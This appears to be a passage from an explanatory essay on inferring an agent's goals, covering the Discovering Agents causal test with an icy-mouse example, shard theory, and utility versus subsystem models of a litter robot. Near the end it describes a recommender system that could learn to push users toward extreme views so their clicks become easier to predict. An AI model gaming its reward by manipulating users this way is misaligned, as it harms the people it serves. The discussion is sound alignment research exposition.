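Opening up the robot would help with part of the problem, because if changing an internal signal changes what the robot does, it isn't following a fixed routine that ignores such signals. But looking inside may not reveal the sign of $R$. When *E. coli* responds to its CheA signal, for example, its behavior can be described as seeking something good or avoiding something bad, and the choice of description makes no difference to the cell. The sign would matter to an assistant trying to give the litter robot what it wanted, because if the assistant settled on $-R$, it would keep the robot away from its charger.

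### Changing what actions do

An experimenter can also change the consequences of the agent's actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is a 90% chance that cheese is in the right-hand square and a 10% chance that it is in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

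$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

compared with 0.30 if it heads left. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time. Heading left becomes the better choice, with a 70% chance of success. A mouse that learns about the ice and switches direction is responding to what its actions do.

A further test shows whether the mouse wants to be on the right for its own sake. The experimenter makes the cheese equally easy to get from either square and then changes the ice. If the mouse no longer adjusts, it wanted to be on the right only to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm that labels some variables in a causal model as decisions and others as utilities.

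Such experiments count against the indifferent planner, because a fixed routine would not change with the ice. However, the routine might have included a different response for each kind of ice all along. To exclude that, we have to assume that a single planner and reward will also apply in untested conditions. The experiments can't exclude the anti-rational planner, because reversing the signs of both planner and reward leaves the behaviour the same on any ice. Kenton and colleagues' proof excludes it by assuming that agents maximise expected utility.

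Under their definition, a policy that has finished training generally isn't an agent, but its training process is. Likewise, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers does count, because they would have designed it differently if the heater cooled the room. This distinction works less well for a language model that can read a description of the new conditions and change its approach without further training.

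*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the algorithm can find an agent in one causal model but none in an essentially identical model with some variables left out. It proposes a graded measure of goal-directedness instead of a yes-or-no test. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on which variables are included. For example, they describe an actor and its critic as two agents, because the actor chooses whatever the critic rates highly while the critic tries to predict the reward. With fewer variables, the same machine is one agent seeking reward. Both descriptions are accurate, but treating the critic as the only agent would wrongly suggest that the machine wasn't trying to influence its reward.

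### Four models of one robot

The litter robot could be modelled as a single utility maximiser, with one function covering charge, litter and travel. A bare policy would list what it does in each situation. A third model divides it into subsystems, such as one for charging and one for litter, that compete to determine its actions. In a hybrid model, local parts assign values to the options, and those values are put on a common scale at the wheels. The models differ most in their predictions of how the robot will behave when something changes.

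| Model | New option: a slow solar charger | New need: the battery drains faster | Component cut: the charger detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximiser | Uses it whenever the charge is worth the time | Every choice involving charge shifts at the same rate | No prediction without further detail |
| Bare policy | No prediction until someone observes it | Predicts only for situations already on the list | No prediction |
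| Competing subsystems | Ignores it unless it sets off the charging subsystem | Charges more, but mainly where that subsystem is active | Stops charging but still collects litter |
| Hybrid | Ignores it unless a local part recognises it, then weighs it against litter | Choices at the wheels shift together, while some local values may lag | Stops charging; cutting the comparison instead would disrupt choices between the two |

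Shard theory, an informal proposal that the AI researcher Quintin Pope and a co-author published in 2022, is a version of the subsystem model. It holds that a reward strengthens whatever processing led to it, in situations like the one where that happened. The result is a collection of "shards", influences on behaviour that become active in particular contexts. A robot rewarded for charging might learn to approach chargers when it sees them, without necessarily acquiring a general desire for a full battery. This description fits the maze network that headed sometimes for the cheese and sometimes for the corner where cheese used to be.

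A utility function that gave some value to the cheese and some to the corner would also fit the agent's behaviour. Shard theory makes few precise predictions because it doesn't specify how strong each shard should be or exactly how shards combine. The clearest test is to disable one suspected shard and see whether only one kind of behaviour disappears.

An agent may create subsystems deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that builds houses and assigns the stairs to a subsystem whose only goal is to build them. The subsystem's goal has to be simpler than the whole goal, or dividing the work would be pointless, but the subsystem should still value stairs only as parts of houses. An observer who saw only the staircases might mistake the subsystem's goal for the whole agent's.

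### The case for one utility function

The utility model is compact, which is a great advantage. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward function is usually much shorter than the policy it leads to, especially when the task requires planning. Suppose the litter robot works in a building with 40 rooms, the litter can be in any of them, and the battery has ten levels. A complete policy has to cover $40 \times 40 \times 10 = 16{,}000$ situations. A utility function might need only a map and three numbers: the value of litter and the penalties for each metre travelled and for a flat battery.

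The utility model also extends to new situations. If someone locks a corridor, thousands of entries in the policy may be wrong, whereas only the map has to be corrected in the utility model. This works even if the robot contains no utility function, as long as its choices are consistent and it is good at finding routes.

Both conditions can fail. A utility model would usually predict the Sokoban network's routes correctly, but not when a longer route happened to connect first. It would also suit a large language model in a single role better than one whose role keeps changing. The most sensible approach is to use a single utility function in contexts where tests have shown that it works, and a hybrid to predict the effect of a new context or of a change to the agent's parts.

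### Finding and changing an agent's goal

Anyone who claims to have found an agent's goal should say where they drew the agent's boundary, how competent they assumed it to be, and in which contexts they tested it. Varying the consequences of its actions is more informative than watching it repeat the same task. A robot that goes to its charger every evening might want a full battery or might just go to that corner. Moving the charger would help to tell these apart, and so would unplugging it without moving it, as long as the robot had a chance to learn about the change.

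Changing an agent's goal requires changing whatever produces its behaviour. Rewriting the reward function of a trained robot has no effect unless engineers train it again, because the robot no longer uses that function. The agent that books trains can be changed in at least two places, its notes and its network. If its user deletes the remark about price from the notes, the network may write the same thing before the next trip. If the developers retrain the network to favour comfort but leave an old note saying that price matters most, the agent may keep booking the early train.

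A new reward can also preserve the old incentive. Some researchers worried that a system that recommends content might push people towards extreme views, because that would make their clicks easier to predict and so easier to get. One proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues show that this may not help, because a user model built from records of past clicks would reflect how people change in response to recommendations, and the system could still learn to exploit those changes.

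When an agent's values are in several places, a successful test after engineers try to change them may show only that one place has changed. Engineers should also test the agent in other roles, with other needs, and with and without its notes. They should rebuild any probe that reads the agent's internal values, because retraining can make the old probe almost useless, as it did with Qwen.
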